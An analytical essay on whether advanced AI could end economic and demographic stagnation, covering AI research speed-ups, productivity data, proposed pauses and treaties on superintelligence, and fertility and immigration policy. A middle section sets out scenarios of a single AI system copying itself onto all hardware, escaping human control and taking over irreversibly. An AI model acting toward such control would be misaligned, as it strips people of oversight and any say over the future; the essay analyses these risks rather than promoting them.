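The most striking evidence that AI can do research comes from mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. In October OpenAI released further results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents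 finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Mathematics has few bottlenecks, because a proof requires no laboratory, patients or factory, and a formal version, where one exists, takes very little effort to check. In most other fields, researchers have to test ideas in the real world. AI's record in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that it can have good ideas, but weaker evidence about how fast those ideas will raise productivity.

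OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures more ordinary work, the tasks that the company's own researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI reports the estimated share that agents completed without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Agents' performance is also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Staff told OpenAI that agents had poor research judgement, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights.

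The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that AI models at another company, Anthropic, were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance had probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic had estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. If that work had needed none of the researchers' time, and they had moved their time to the rest, the weak-links formula with σ at 0.3 would imply a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that weak links do not prevent a substantial acceleration in a field that runs mostly on software.

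These figures are for people working with better tools. Better tools, like better schooling, raise the Empty Planet's ceiling on income but don't remove it. AI would remove it only if it could do research that didn't depend on the number of human researchers.

### Why the economy shows so little

AI has had little visible effect on the economy's productivity so far. Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman explains that most of the equipment is imported and so adds nothing to GDP. These estimates count extra spending but not any gain from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of that gain "debatable and not large".

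Productivity figures are slightly better for labour than for technology. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that in July 2026 Furman put American labour productivity growth at 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, with AI adding perhaps half a percentage point in total. Labour productivity rose by about 14 per cent over that period, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the rise.

Labour productivity can rise just because workers have more equipment, and TFP excludes that effect. The economist Ilian Mihov told the same reporter that TFP did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that he calculates a fall in TFP for 2026. Part-year TFP estimates are uncertain, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but it does not show a boom. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small, and that the recent pickup in growth mostly began before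 generative AI spread. The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the pickup. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but this explains little of the overall change.

Research can progress rapidly while the economy grows slowly, and the simplest reason is that the sector that benefits may be a small part of the economy. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if everything software does became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3.

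*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveys American executives, also describes AI adoption as "widespread but shallow" and finds that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now, most have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 per cent have made large gains. If that tenth of firms raised productivity by 10 per cent while another tenth lost 5 per cent, overall productivity would rise by only 0.5 per cent.

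Trials of AI tools can also overstate productivity gains in ordinary workplaces. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that trial participants often receive instructions and training on the exact task, while most workers do not.

These explanations imply that the gains will arrive later. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted in Fortune (2026), compare the present with the mid-1990s, just before computers brought a productivity boom, but that boom lasted only about a decade. Most forecasts for AI are of a similar size. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, and rejects the idea of 10 per cent. An extra point a year would reverse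 much of the slowdown since the 1970s. It would not show whether machines can replace researchers altogether, because all these forecasts concern AI that people use as a tool.

### Permits, trials and vetoes

If institutions are what slows growth, more ideas may not help much. An economy's productivity is an average of its firms' productivity, weighted by market share, so it can rise because firms improve or because more productive firms win customers from less productive ones. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets, citing work by Decker and colleagues which finds that the average American firm improved as fast as before, while less productive firms gained market share. The stock market also values the average new patent less than it used to.

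AI could still raise productivity in a market with poor competition. Suppose one firm produces 120 units per worker and another 80, and each has half the workers, so the average is 100. The average would rise to 110 if the better firm grew to three quarters of the workforce. It would also rise to 110 if AI made both firms 10 per cent more productive, even if no customer switched. Poor competition reduces what the economy gets from new ideas, but it matters less when AI improves every firm at once.

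Growiec and Prettner argue the opposite, that AI would remove such obstacles. In their account, firms that rely on slow human decisions lose to rivals that do not, and people will eventually exploit any large opportunity that a rule leaves unused. This is plausible for company procedures and for rivalry between countries, especially in military technology, but less convincing for planning law. A city that refuses new housing doesn't go out of business, and American construction has been falling behind other industries for fifty years without competition removing the rules.

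Clinical trials limit how much AI could speed up the development of a medicine, but AI could still increase the number of medicines that succeed. If a new medicine took four years in the laboratory, six in trials and one in review, making the laboratory work instantaneous would cut the total only from eleven years to seven. Measuring five-year survival takes five years, so trials that depend on it would remain slow unless regulators accepted earlier signs of success. But if AI picked better candidates, so that two in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines without any change in the rules.

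AI can quickly draft environmental impact statements, but also objections and lawsuits, so it could either speed up or slow down permitting. In Olson's theory, consumers rarely fight a tariff that costs them $1.50 each because the afternoon it would take is worth more to them than that. Cheap AI agents might do the work for them, which would weaken narrow interest groups. But those groups would have agents too, and a profession that controls its own licences has good reason to keep AI out of its work. The case for haste depends on AI making institutions less obstructive, but it could instead give them more to block.

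### Birth rates

AI could make an ageing society affordable without changing birth rates. In the earlier example, a fall from three to two people of working age for each person over 65 lowered output per adult by 11 per cent over 25 years. Output per worker would have to rise by an extra 12.5 per cent to make up for this. If AI raised annual productivity growth by one percentage point, as Furman expects, this extra rise would take about 12 years.

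There is little evidence on how AI affects birth rates, partly because it is so new. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it could hardly have influenced any birth before the second half of 2023, and fertility had been falling for decades by then. AI might encourage people to have children if it made childcare and housework cheaper. It might discourage them if it raised wages, since they would give up more income by taking time off work, or if it made the job market difficult, which could lead young people to postpone starting a family. Carollo and colleagues find some sign that AI is already affecting workers early in their careers.

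AI might make depopulation harder to reverse. In Jones's policy trap, the planner wants more children because they will have ideas that benefit everyone else. If machines supplied the ideas, that reason for raising fertility would disappear. AI could then end stagnation while the population decline that caused it continued.

### A stagnation of AI's own making

Advanced AI could also cause stagnation by giving a few companies or governments power that nobody else can challenge. A mild version would look like the existing decline in business dynamism. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. If such firms came to own most of the AI systems that do research, they would, like other dominant firms, have a reason to hold back inventions that compete with their products.

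Growiec and Prettner describe a much more extreme version. They expect competition to remove slow human decisions, and human control with them, as people hand more and more choices to AI. Because software can be copied perfectly onto any available hardware, one system could run everywhere, and they think one would probably come to dominate the others. They expect this to be irreversible, since AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

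A takeover of this kind need not stop technology. Output might grow by 20 or 30 per cent a year while people had no say over its use. Technology would stagnate only if whoever was in control, human or machine, decided that new inventions threatened their position. That stagnation could last far longer than the ordinary kind. MacAskill expected recovery because cultures keep changing until one of them restarts growth, but this reasoning fails if a single system that neither ages nor dies enforces one set of values. The yearly chance of a restart, r, would then be close to zero, making this the nearest thing to an absorbing state other than extinction.

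For longtermists, this considerably weakens the escape premise. If an ordinary standstill would put 5 per cent of humanity's future at risk, a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI locks in a permanent standstill would cancel the benefit of escaping the ordinary one.

The chance of lock-in probably also depends on Φ. When Φ is below 1, each further advance is harder for the leaders in AI, and followers who copy them can keep up. When Φ is above 1, growth speeds up as technology improves, so even a small lead can widen until nobody else can catch up. A single company, government or AI system could therefore take control most easily under the same conditions in which AI would most reliably end demographic stagnation.

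## Whether delaying AI would entrench stagnation

The fifth premise of the argument for haste is that a delay could make a slowdown hard to escape by reducing the chance that anyone ever builds advanced AI. How plausible this is depends mostly on the length of the delay, and current proposals range from a few weeks to forever.

### Current proposals for delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

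Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on AI's overall progress looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, of a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

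Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay the full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking.

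| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Even if the true delays were ten times longer, the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about a year.

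Other proposed delays would last years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. Gould and Bostock think his waiting periods would not provide that much time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the delay would give society more time to prepare. The scenario is far from stagnation, because weaker AI continues to spread and only 8 per cent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s.

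The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10^24 calculations. Several models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, had already been trained with about four times as many.

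Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, go furthest. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a similar ban of "unlimited duration". Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### Hanson's deadline

A delay could be fatal if the world shrank too much in the meantime to build advanced AI. The best-known version of this worry is Hanson's estimate that at most about a century's worth of innovation remains, which he derives from a short calculation in an Overcoming Bias post.

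He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. The economy doubles every D years until it peaks, then halves every H years. Everything it produces after the peak adds up to a finite total, which is H / ln 2 times a year's output at the peak. An economy that had kept growing would produce (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) times that yearly output in T years. Setting the two equal gives

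T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

All innovation after the peak would therefore equal only T more years of ordinary growth. Hanson takes D to be 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and expects the peak in about 30 years. He calculates H from fertility. At 1.05 children per woman, for example, the population halves every 30-year generation. The last column extends his figures to show when the economy would fall to half its present size.

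| Children per woman | H (years) | T (years) | Innovation left, including 30 years before the peak | Economy falls to half its present size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 28 | 58 years' worth | in about 100 years |
| 1.48 | 60 | 43 | 73 years' worth | in about 165 years |
| 1.68 | 120 | 62 | 92 years' worth | in about 300 years |

Hanson's doubt that human-level AI would arrive in time looked outdated by late 2026, given the pace of AI progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects forecasts that people shortened after METR's November report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Even if a four-year forecast is off by a factor of ten, superintelligence would still arrive well within the shortest of Hanson's limits.

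Hanson was right that a delay uses up some of the margin, but the margin is now several decades. If superintelligence came in 2040 instead of 2030, the world economy would still be growing under his assumptions.

Hanson also points out that the limits are amounts of innovation, not dates. When H is 60, half of the post-peak innovation would still lie ahead 60 years after the peak, so a project that needed a fixed amount of research could restart long after the economy began to shrink. On Hanson's doubling time, the world economy was half its present size in the early 2000s, when companies already made sophisticated computer chips, though far weaker than today's. If AI research restarted when the economy had shrunk back to that size, and took the same share of output as now, the world could still do the equivalent of at least 22 years of research at today's annual rate.

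That calculation is probably too generous, because AI research has been growing much faster than the economy, and the next four years of research may need far more than four times this year's effort. Complex products also need many narrow specialists, as Geruso and Spears argue about vaccines, and a smaller world might lose the ability to make advanced chips well before its economy had halved. Even so, in a world where fertility has fallen to 1.05, the window seems likely to stay open for most of a century. Jones's policy trap, which concerns birth rates and not AI, has a similarly distant deadline. A delay of ten or twenty years would not close the window unless it led to a much longer delay.

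### Technologies that stayed halted

Opponents of delay often argue that temporary bans tend to become permanent. The history of nuclear power gives this argument some support. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and its voters rejected a return in 2011. Germany closed its last three in 2023. These decisions did not stop other countries from building reactors, and China, which had no working reactor in 1990, now has more than fifty. But the world generated only about as much nuclear electricity in 2024 as in 2006, despite economic growth over that period.

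A long break can also make it harder to start again. American companies began almost no new reactors for three decades after the late 1970s, although the country never banned them. When the Vogtle plant in Georgia added two, they took seven years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because builders and suppliers were out of practice. A thirty-year ban on AI research would cause the same problem, but a three-year ban probably would not, because most of the same researchers would still be working.

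Supersonic flight is a weaker example. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of noise, and the rule still applied in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal it. Concorde kept flying across the Atlantic until 2003. It burned so much fuel for so few passengers that airlines might have abandoned supersonic flight even without the ban.

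Some research halts have been short. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin. The American government also paused funding for experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause after about three years, once officials had written a procedure for reviewing such experiments. People tend to remember the bans that lasted, so a list of famous cases will exaggerate how often temporary halts become permanent.

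The recombinant DNA pause was easy to lift because the scientists who had stopped wanted to resume, and they wrote the conditions themselves. Few Italian voters, by contrast, stood to gain much from a new reactor. AI in 2026 is closer to recombinant DNA in this respect, because its developers would gain enormously if a pause ended. Olson's theory predicts that a small group with so much at stake will lobby effectively. But that pressure would weaken over time. After a thirty-year ban, the companies might have closed or moved into other businesses, and few voters would miss a technology they had never used.

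### Older voters, public debt and robots

Ageing societies might also become less willing or able to invest in AI. Pensions and health care take a growing share of public budgets, and slow growth makes government debt harder to sustain. Suppose a government owes as much as the country earns in a year and pays 2 per cent interest. If the economy also grows by 2 per cent, the government can keep its debt from outgrowing the economy by balancing its budget before interest. If growth stops, it needs a surplus before interest of 2 per cent of national income. The American federal government spends well under 1 per cent of national income on research, so an adjustment of that size could easily force cuts to research.

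This matters less for AI than for most research, because private companies fund most AI research. Ageing also gives companies a reason to automate. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose workforces aged faster between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s installed more industrial robots. Ageing alone accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in robot installation. They argue that ageing makes middle-aged manual workers scarce, so firms look for machines to do the work. Countries that aged faster also patented more automation technology.

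The evidence concerns factory robots, and firms might respond differently to machines that replace scientists or managers. It also shows that ageing countries automate more, not that they grow faster overall. Still, it contradicts the simple claim that old societies avoid adopting new machines.

Older voters may also have more to gain from AI than younger ones. Bostrom argues that people who are old or ill should generally prefer earlier superintelligence, because they are less likely to live long enough to benefit from the medical advances it might bring if it is delayed. He adds that many of them would accept some delay for their grandchildren's sake, and that younger people might accept less delay for their parents' sake. An ageing electorate could therefore press a government to end a pause sooner.

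### Who could end a global ban

Competition limits any pause by a single company or country. Amodei wrote in his November essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years.

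In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Because of this competition, a pause by the leading developer alone would expire when a competitor caught up, which is why Bostrom considers it relatively attractive. Such a pause would be unlikely to entrench stagnation.

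He also thinks a badly designed pause could make AI arrive more suddenly. If companies kept improving chips and algorithms while governments banned large training runs, developers could advance abruptly once the ban ended, or people might eventually train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Both outcomes would be dangerous for reasons other than stagnation.

The entrenchment argument applies much better to a strict global ban, because the rules that make such a ban effective also block the usual ways out of it. Under both draft agreements, governments would restrict research on better chips and algorithms, so the technology would not keep improving while the ban lasted. States could use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including countries that had never signed. Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced global ban could become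 permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere.

Delay could continue indefinitely without anyone intending it. Bostrom suggests that the people who control the timing might always belong to a group that prefers to wait. Healthy 50-year-old leaders might reasonably decide that superintelligence would be safer in twenty years. Twenty years later, a new set of healthy 50-year-olds might face the same choice and come to the same conclusion. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but he is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

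The rules for ending a ban also matter. Under the Yudkowsky and Soares treaty, an amendment fails if any member state votes against it. If there were 150 members and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that none objected would be only 22 per cent. The institute's *Summary* of its own agreement describes an easier procedure, in which amendments need the consent of an Executive Council made up at first of only the United States and China. Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years. Under either, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate with measures to ensure that it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

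The conditions for lifting a ban could be equally hard to meet. Lifland wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and thinks this will take many years. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the main alignment problems are solved. If these conditions were never met, a conditional ban would become permanent. Its supporters could reply that the ban should then continue.

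Treaties of unlimited duration do end, however. The notes to the Yudkowsky and Soares draft cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 and the United States left in 2019. Suppose a global ban on advanced AI had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. At a fertility rate of 1.05, the world economy might halve in about a century, and the ban would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting that long. At a rate of 1.48, the halving might take about 165 years, and the ban's chance of lasting would be less than 4 per cent. If the yearly chance of collapse were only 0.5 per cent, those figures would rise to about 61 and 44 per cent. The danger therefore depends heavily on how firmly states would enforce the ban, and many supporters want very firm enforcement.

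People under a ban would still have some help from AI. The institute's agreement would preserve access to current systems and permit narrow ones for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Like other research tools, these systems would raise the ceiling on income in the Empty Planet scenario but not remove it.

Negotiators could also reduce the risk of entrenchment by giving the ban a fixed term, such as 20 years, and requiring every major power to agree to a renewal. A single objector could then end the ban instead of prolonging it. But one impatient government could end it before anyone knew how to build advanced AI safely.

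## Remedies that do not need general AI

Society has sources of growth other than AI, contrary to a premise of Thiel's argument for accepting it. Governments can try to raise birth rates, move more people into research, fund research better, or loosen the rules that slow firms down. These remedies differ greatly in the size and speed of their effects, and the idea production function offers a rough way to compare them.

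### What one push can do

Most of these remedies make people permanently richer by a fixed proportion (a level effect), and few permanently raise the rate at which people get richer (a growth effect). This difference follows from β.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles once and stays at twice what it would have been. With λ at 1, A^β is proportional in the long run to all the research ever done, so it ends up twice as high. With β at 3, technology ends up higher by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2. This 26 per cent gain is about what 23 years of growth at 1 per cent would bring.

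The gain also arrives slowly. The table assumes a constant population and initial growth of 1 per cent a year.

| Years after the doubling | Growth without it | Growth with it | Gain in the level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 2.00% | none |
| 25 | 0.57% | 0.80% | 13% |
| 50 | 0.40% | 0.50% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.29% | 20% |
| 300 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 24% |

Growth doubles at first, but within a century it is almost back to where it would have been. If population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the eventual gain is smaller, about 20 per cent, because less research lies ahead. These results are sensitive to β. If β were one half, which the patent evidence would allow, doubling research once would eventually raise technology fourfold in a constant population, and most of the remedies below would look far stronger.

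### Paying people to have children

Governments have tested cash payments, childcare and parental leave many times. In *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility*, Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues (2023) review studies that compare people affected by a policy change with similar people who were not. When Quebec raised its payments to parents in 1988, births rose by about 12 per cent. A Spanish child benefit raised births by 5 per cent, and they fell again when the government withdrew it. Local cash grants in South Korea raised births by 1 to 5 per cent. Hart and colleagues also warn that researchers are more likely to publish positive results, which probably makes the average effect look larger than it is.

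The cost per extra birth is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Most of the money goes to parents who would have had the child anyway, as Fernández-Villaverde stressed on the Works in Progress podcast. If a payment raises births by 5 per cent, about 20 of every 21 payments go to such parents.

| Estimate | Finding | Implied cost per extra birth |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's baby bonus | $1,000 more per child, births up 6% | about $17,000 |
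| Pooled studies | a benefit worth a year of GDP per person raises births by 14 to 36% | $250,000 to $640,000 at American incomes |
| American projection | $250 billion a year adds 0.2 children per woman | about $550,000 |

The Australian figure comes from thezvi's blog post *Fertility Rate Roundup #1*, which credits the whole rise to the bonus. Births in Australia peaked four years later, during an economic boom, so the true cost was probably higher. The pooled estimate comes from *Expand the Child Tax Credit* by the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for such benefits. The projection comes from AEI's *Hungary’s Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations* (2025), which is sceptical of them. It is reassuring that these two figures roughly agree despite their sources' opposing views.

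On those figures, lifting American fertility from 1.6 to 2.1 would take between 1 and 3 per cent of national income a year, which rich countries could afford. But the calculation assumes that each extra birth costs no more than the last, and no country has shown that such spending works on this scale. According to AEI, no advanced economy with low fertility has returned to replacement level and stayed there.

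Hungary has tried hardest to raise its birth rate, spending around 5 per cent of GDP on family subsidies, including loans that the state forgives as couples have children. Its fertility rate rose from 1.25 in 2010 to 1.59 in 2021, and politicians abroad praised the result. Lutz, Sobotka and Zeman (2024), in *Evaluating pronatalist policies with TFR brings misleading conclusions*, attribute most of the rise to the timing of births. As a rough rule, if the average age at birth rises by r years each year, postponement lowers the yearly rate to (1 − r) times the number of children women will eventually have, so the rate rises when postponement slows, even if women have no more children.

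Between 2000 and 2010 the age of Hungarian mothers at their first birth rose from 25.1 to 27.7, so r, the yearly rise in that age, was about 0.26. In the next decade the age rose only to 28.4, and r was 0.07. If women had been on course to have 1.6 children each throughout, the yearly fertility rate would have risen 26 per cent, from 1.18 to 1.49. The recorded rise was 27 per cent. This calculation is crude because it applies the timing of first births to all births, but the better measure that Lutz and his co-authors use also barely changed.

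Fertility then fell, although the government had not cut its support in any major way, as the Warsaw think tank OSW (2025) notes. Gaál (2026), in *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows*, gives a rate of 1.29 for the first ten months of 2026. Hungary might have had even fewer births without the subsidies. One detail counts against the subsidies, though. The housing grant paid far more for a third child than for a first, yet third births fell while first and second births rose, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Is Hungary Experiencing a Policy-Induced Baby Boom?*

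South Korea currently looks more hopeful. Its fertility rate rose from a record low of 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) puts it at 0.90 for the third quarter of 2026, with births up 14.3 per cent over nine months. Cash payments can explain only part of this rise. The economist Emily Oster reports that the state pays about $770 a month for a child under one, which over a year comes to roughly a quarter of GDP per person. The pooled estimate implies that such a payment would raise births by 4 to 9 per cent, even if all of it were new money.

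Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, attributes about 85 per cent of the 2025 increase in Korean births to higher birth rates among women in their thirties, and most of the rest to a larger number of women in their early thirties. Lee thinks some of the higher rate reflects marriages that couples put off during the pandemic, and that it is too early to call the increase a lasting reversal. Marriages fell in August and September 2026, and officials suggested that couples were waiting for a payment to newlyweds that starts next year. Such payments can change when people marry without increasing how many do. Even at a fertility rate of 0.90 children per woman, each Korean generation would be 43 per cent as large as the last.

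South Korea's well-known failure to raise its birth rate also involved less spending on births than the headline figure suggests. The Fuller Project cites a figure of roughly $270 billion, which is under $40,000 for each of the about seven million children born between 2006 and 2023. Much of that money went to programmes only loosely connected with births.

The Nordic countries rely on childcare and parental leave instead of bonuses. Hart and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which each extra percentage point of childcare coverage raised the number of children women had by age 35 by 0.7 per cent. Coverage rose from zero to 60 per cent over several decades, for an estimated total increase of 44 per cent. Yet Norway's fertility rate is about 1.4. If the estimate is right, the rate would be below 1 without public childcare, close to Korea's. Either childcare is offsetting very strong pressures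 that lower Norwegian fertility, or the study overstates the effect of childcare.

Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, favour the explanation that adults now give parenthood a lower priority, and that income and prices matter less than economists tend to assume. If so, every policy of this kind would have limited effect, because governments have few tools for changing attitudes. The Korean figures are some evidence against complete pessimism, since officials there report more positive attitudes to having children.

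Suppose policy did permanently raise fertility by 0.2 children per woman worldwide. In the earlier Empty Planet example, population would then shrink by about 0.6 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent. Growth would fall below 0.1 per cent after 152 years instead of 118, and final income per person would be 1.81 times today's instead of 1.59. The additional children would not become researchers for at least 25 years.

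### Homes and fertility treatment

Housing may raise birth rates more than cash does. Fernández-Villaverde puts it first on his own list, and cites a Brazilian study of a public housing lottery in which winners had about 0.5 more children than losers. The comparison is fair because winners were chosen by chance. But the study does not show that building homes for everyone would have the same effect, and some winners may have just had their children sooner.

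The economists Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney estimate that American government-backed mortgages with small deposits led to about 3 million extra births between 1935 and 1957. That was roughly a tenth of the baby boom, so cheap mortgages were a real but secondary cause. The finding is more persuasive because Kearney is otherwise doubtful about pro-natal policy.

Allowing more homes costs the public budget very little. Fernández-Villaverde calls it a no-regret policy, because people would be better off even if it did not raise births. He has also proposed to the Korean government that the country's top university admit students by lottery from everyone who passes a certain mark, which nobody has tried. The aim is to let parents stop paying to compete over their children's education.

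Fertility treatment helps people who want children but have trouble conceiving because of their age. Hart and colleagues cite American evidence that births among white women aged 35 and over rose by 32 per cent when insurers had to cover it. In Denmark, where the public health service pays, roughly one child in ten is born after treatment. More radically, making eggs from ordinary body cells would remove the age limit. Biologists have done this in mice, and in 2025 a team in Oregon fertilised human eggs made with the nuclei of skin cells, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

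Even a perfect fertility treatment would not reverse much of the decline in births. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that postponement explains a gap of at most 0.3 to 0.4 children per woman between the yearly fertility rate and the number of children women end up having. Better treatment might close more of that gap and help some people who want children but now have none, but it would make no difference for people who have no partner or do not want children.

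### Moving researchers and finding them

Immigration can raise the amount of research the world does, though not the world's population, because the same person tends to discover more in a place with good laboratories and colleagues. In *Falling Fertility, Rising Ageing, and Global Labor Mobility*, Pritchett (2025) considers workers in general and expects that, without migration, the richest countries and China will have fewer than two workers for each person aged 65 or over. Skilled migrants matter for a different reason, since their ideas benefit everyone.

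Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues found that immigrants made up 16 per cent of inventors in the United States between 1990 and 2016 but produced 23 per cent of patents. Their share of innovation rises to 36 per cent when the help they gave to American-born collaborators is included. Some of these immigrants would have invented things had they stayed at home. Ruchir Agarwal, Ina Ganguli and colleagues tried to allow for that by following medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose talent the contest had measured in their teens. Those who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved elsewhere. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues estimate that paying the study costs of top young people who cannot afford to migrate could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42 per cent.

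That figure concerns a very select group. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied ordinary skilled workers using the lottery for American H-1B visas, and found that firms that won an extra visa did not patent noticeably more. The gain from migration probably comes from a small number of exceptional people. If the world's research still rose by 42 per cent, the Empty Planet's final income would be 1.74 times today's, and growth would fall below 0.1 per cent about eight years later than it otherwise would.

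Immigration is the fastest remedy because the people who move have already finished school. It costs the host country little, but the country they leave loses teachers and future employers. It is also among the least popular remedies. In September 2025, the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas.

Talented people who never become researchers are a larger reserve. Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé found that olympiad contestants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer papers than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. Within the United States, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. They calculate that there would be four times as many American inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families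 invented at the rate of white men from the richest fifth of families.

Some ways of finding such children cost very little. When a large school district in Florida began testing every pupil for its gifted programme, instead of relying on parents and teachers to nominate them, the share of poor pupils who qualified nearly tripled. The district then dropped the tests to save money, and the gap between poor pupils and others came back. A ten-year-old identified by such a test will not do research for another fifteen years or so.

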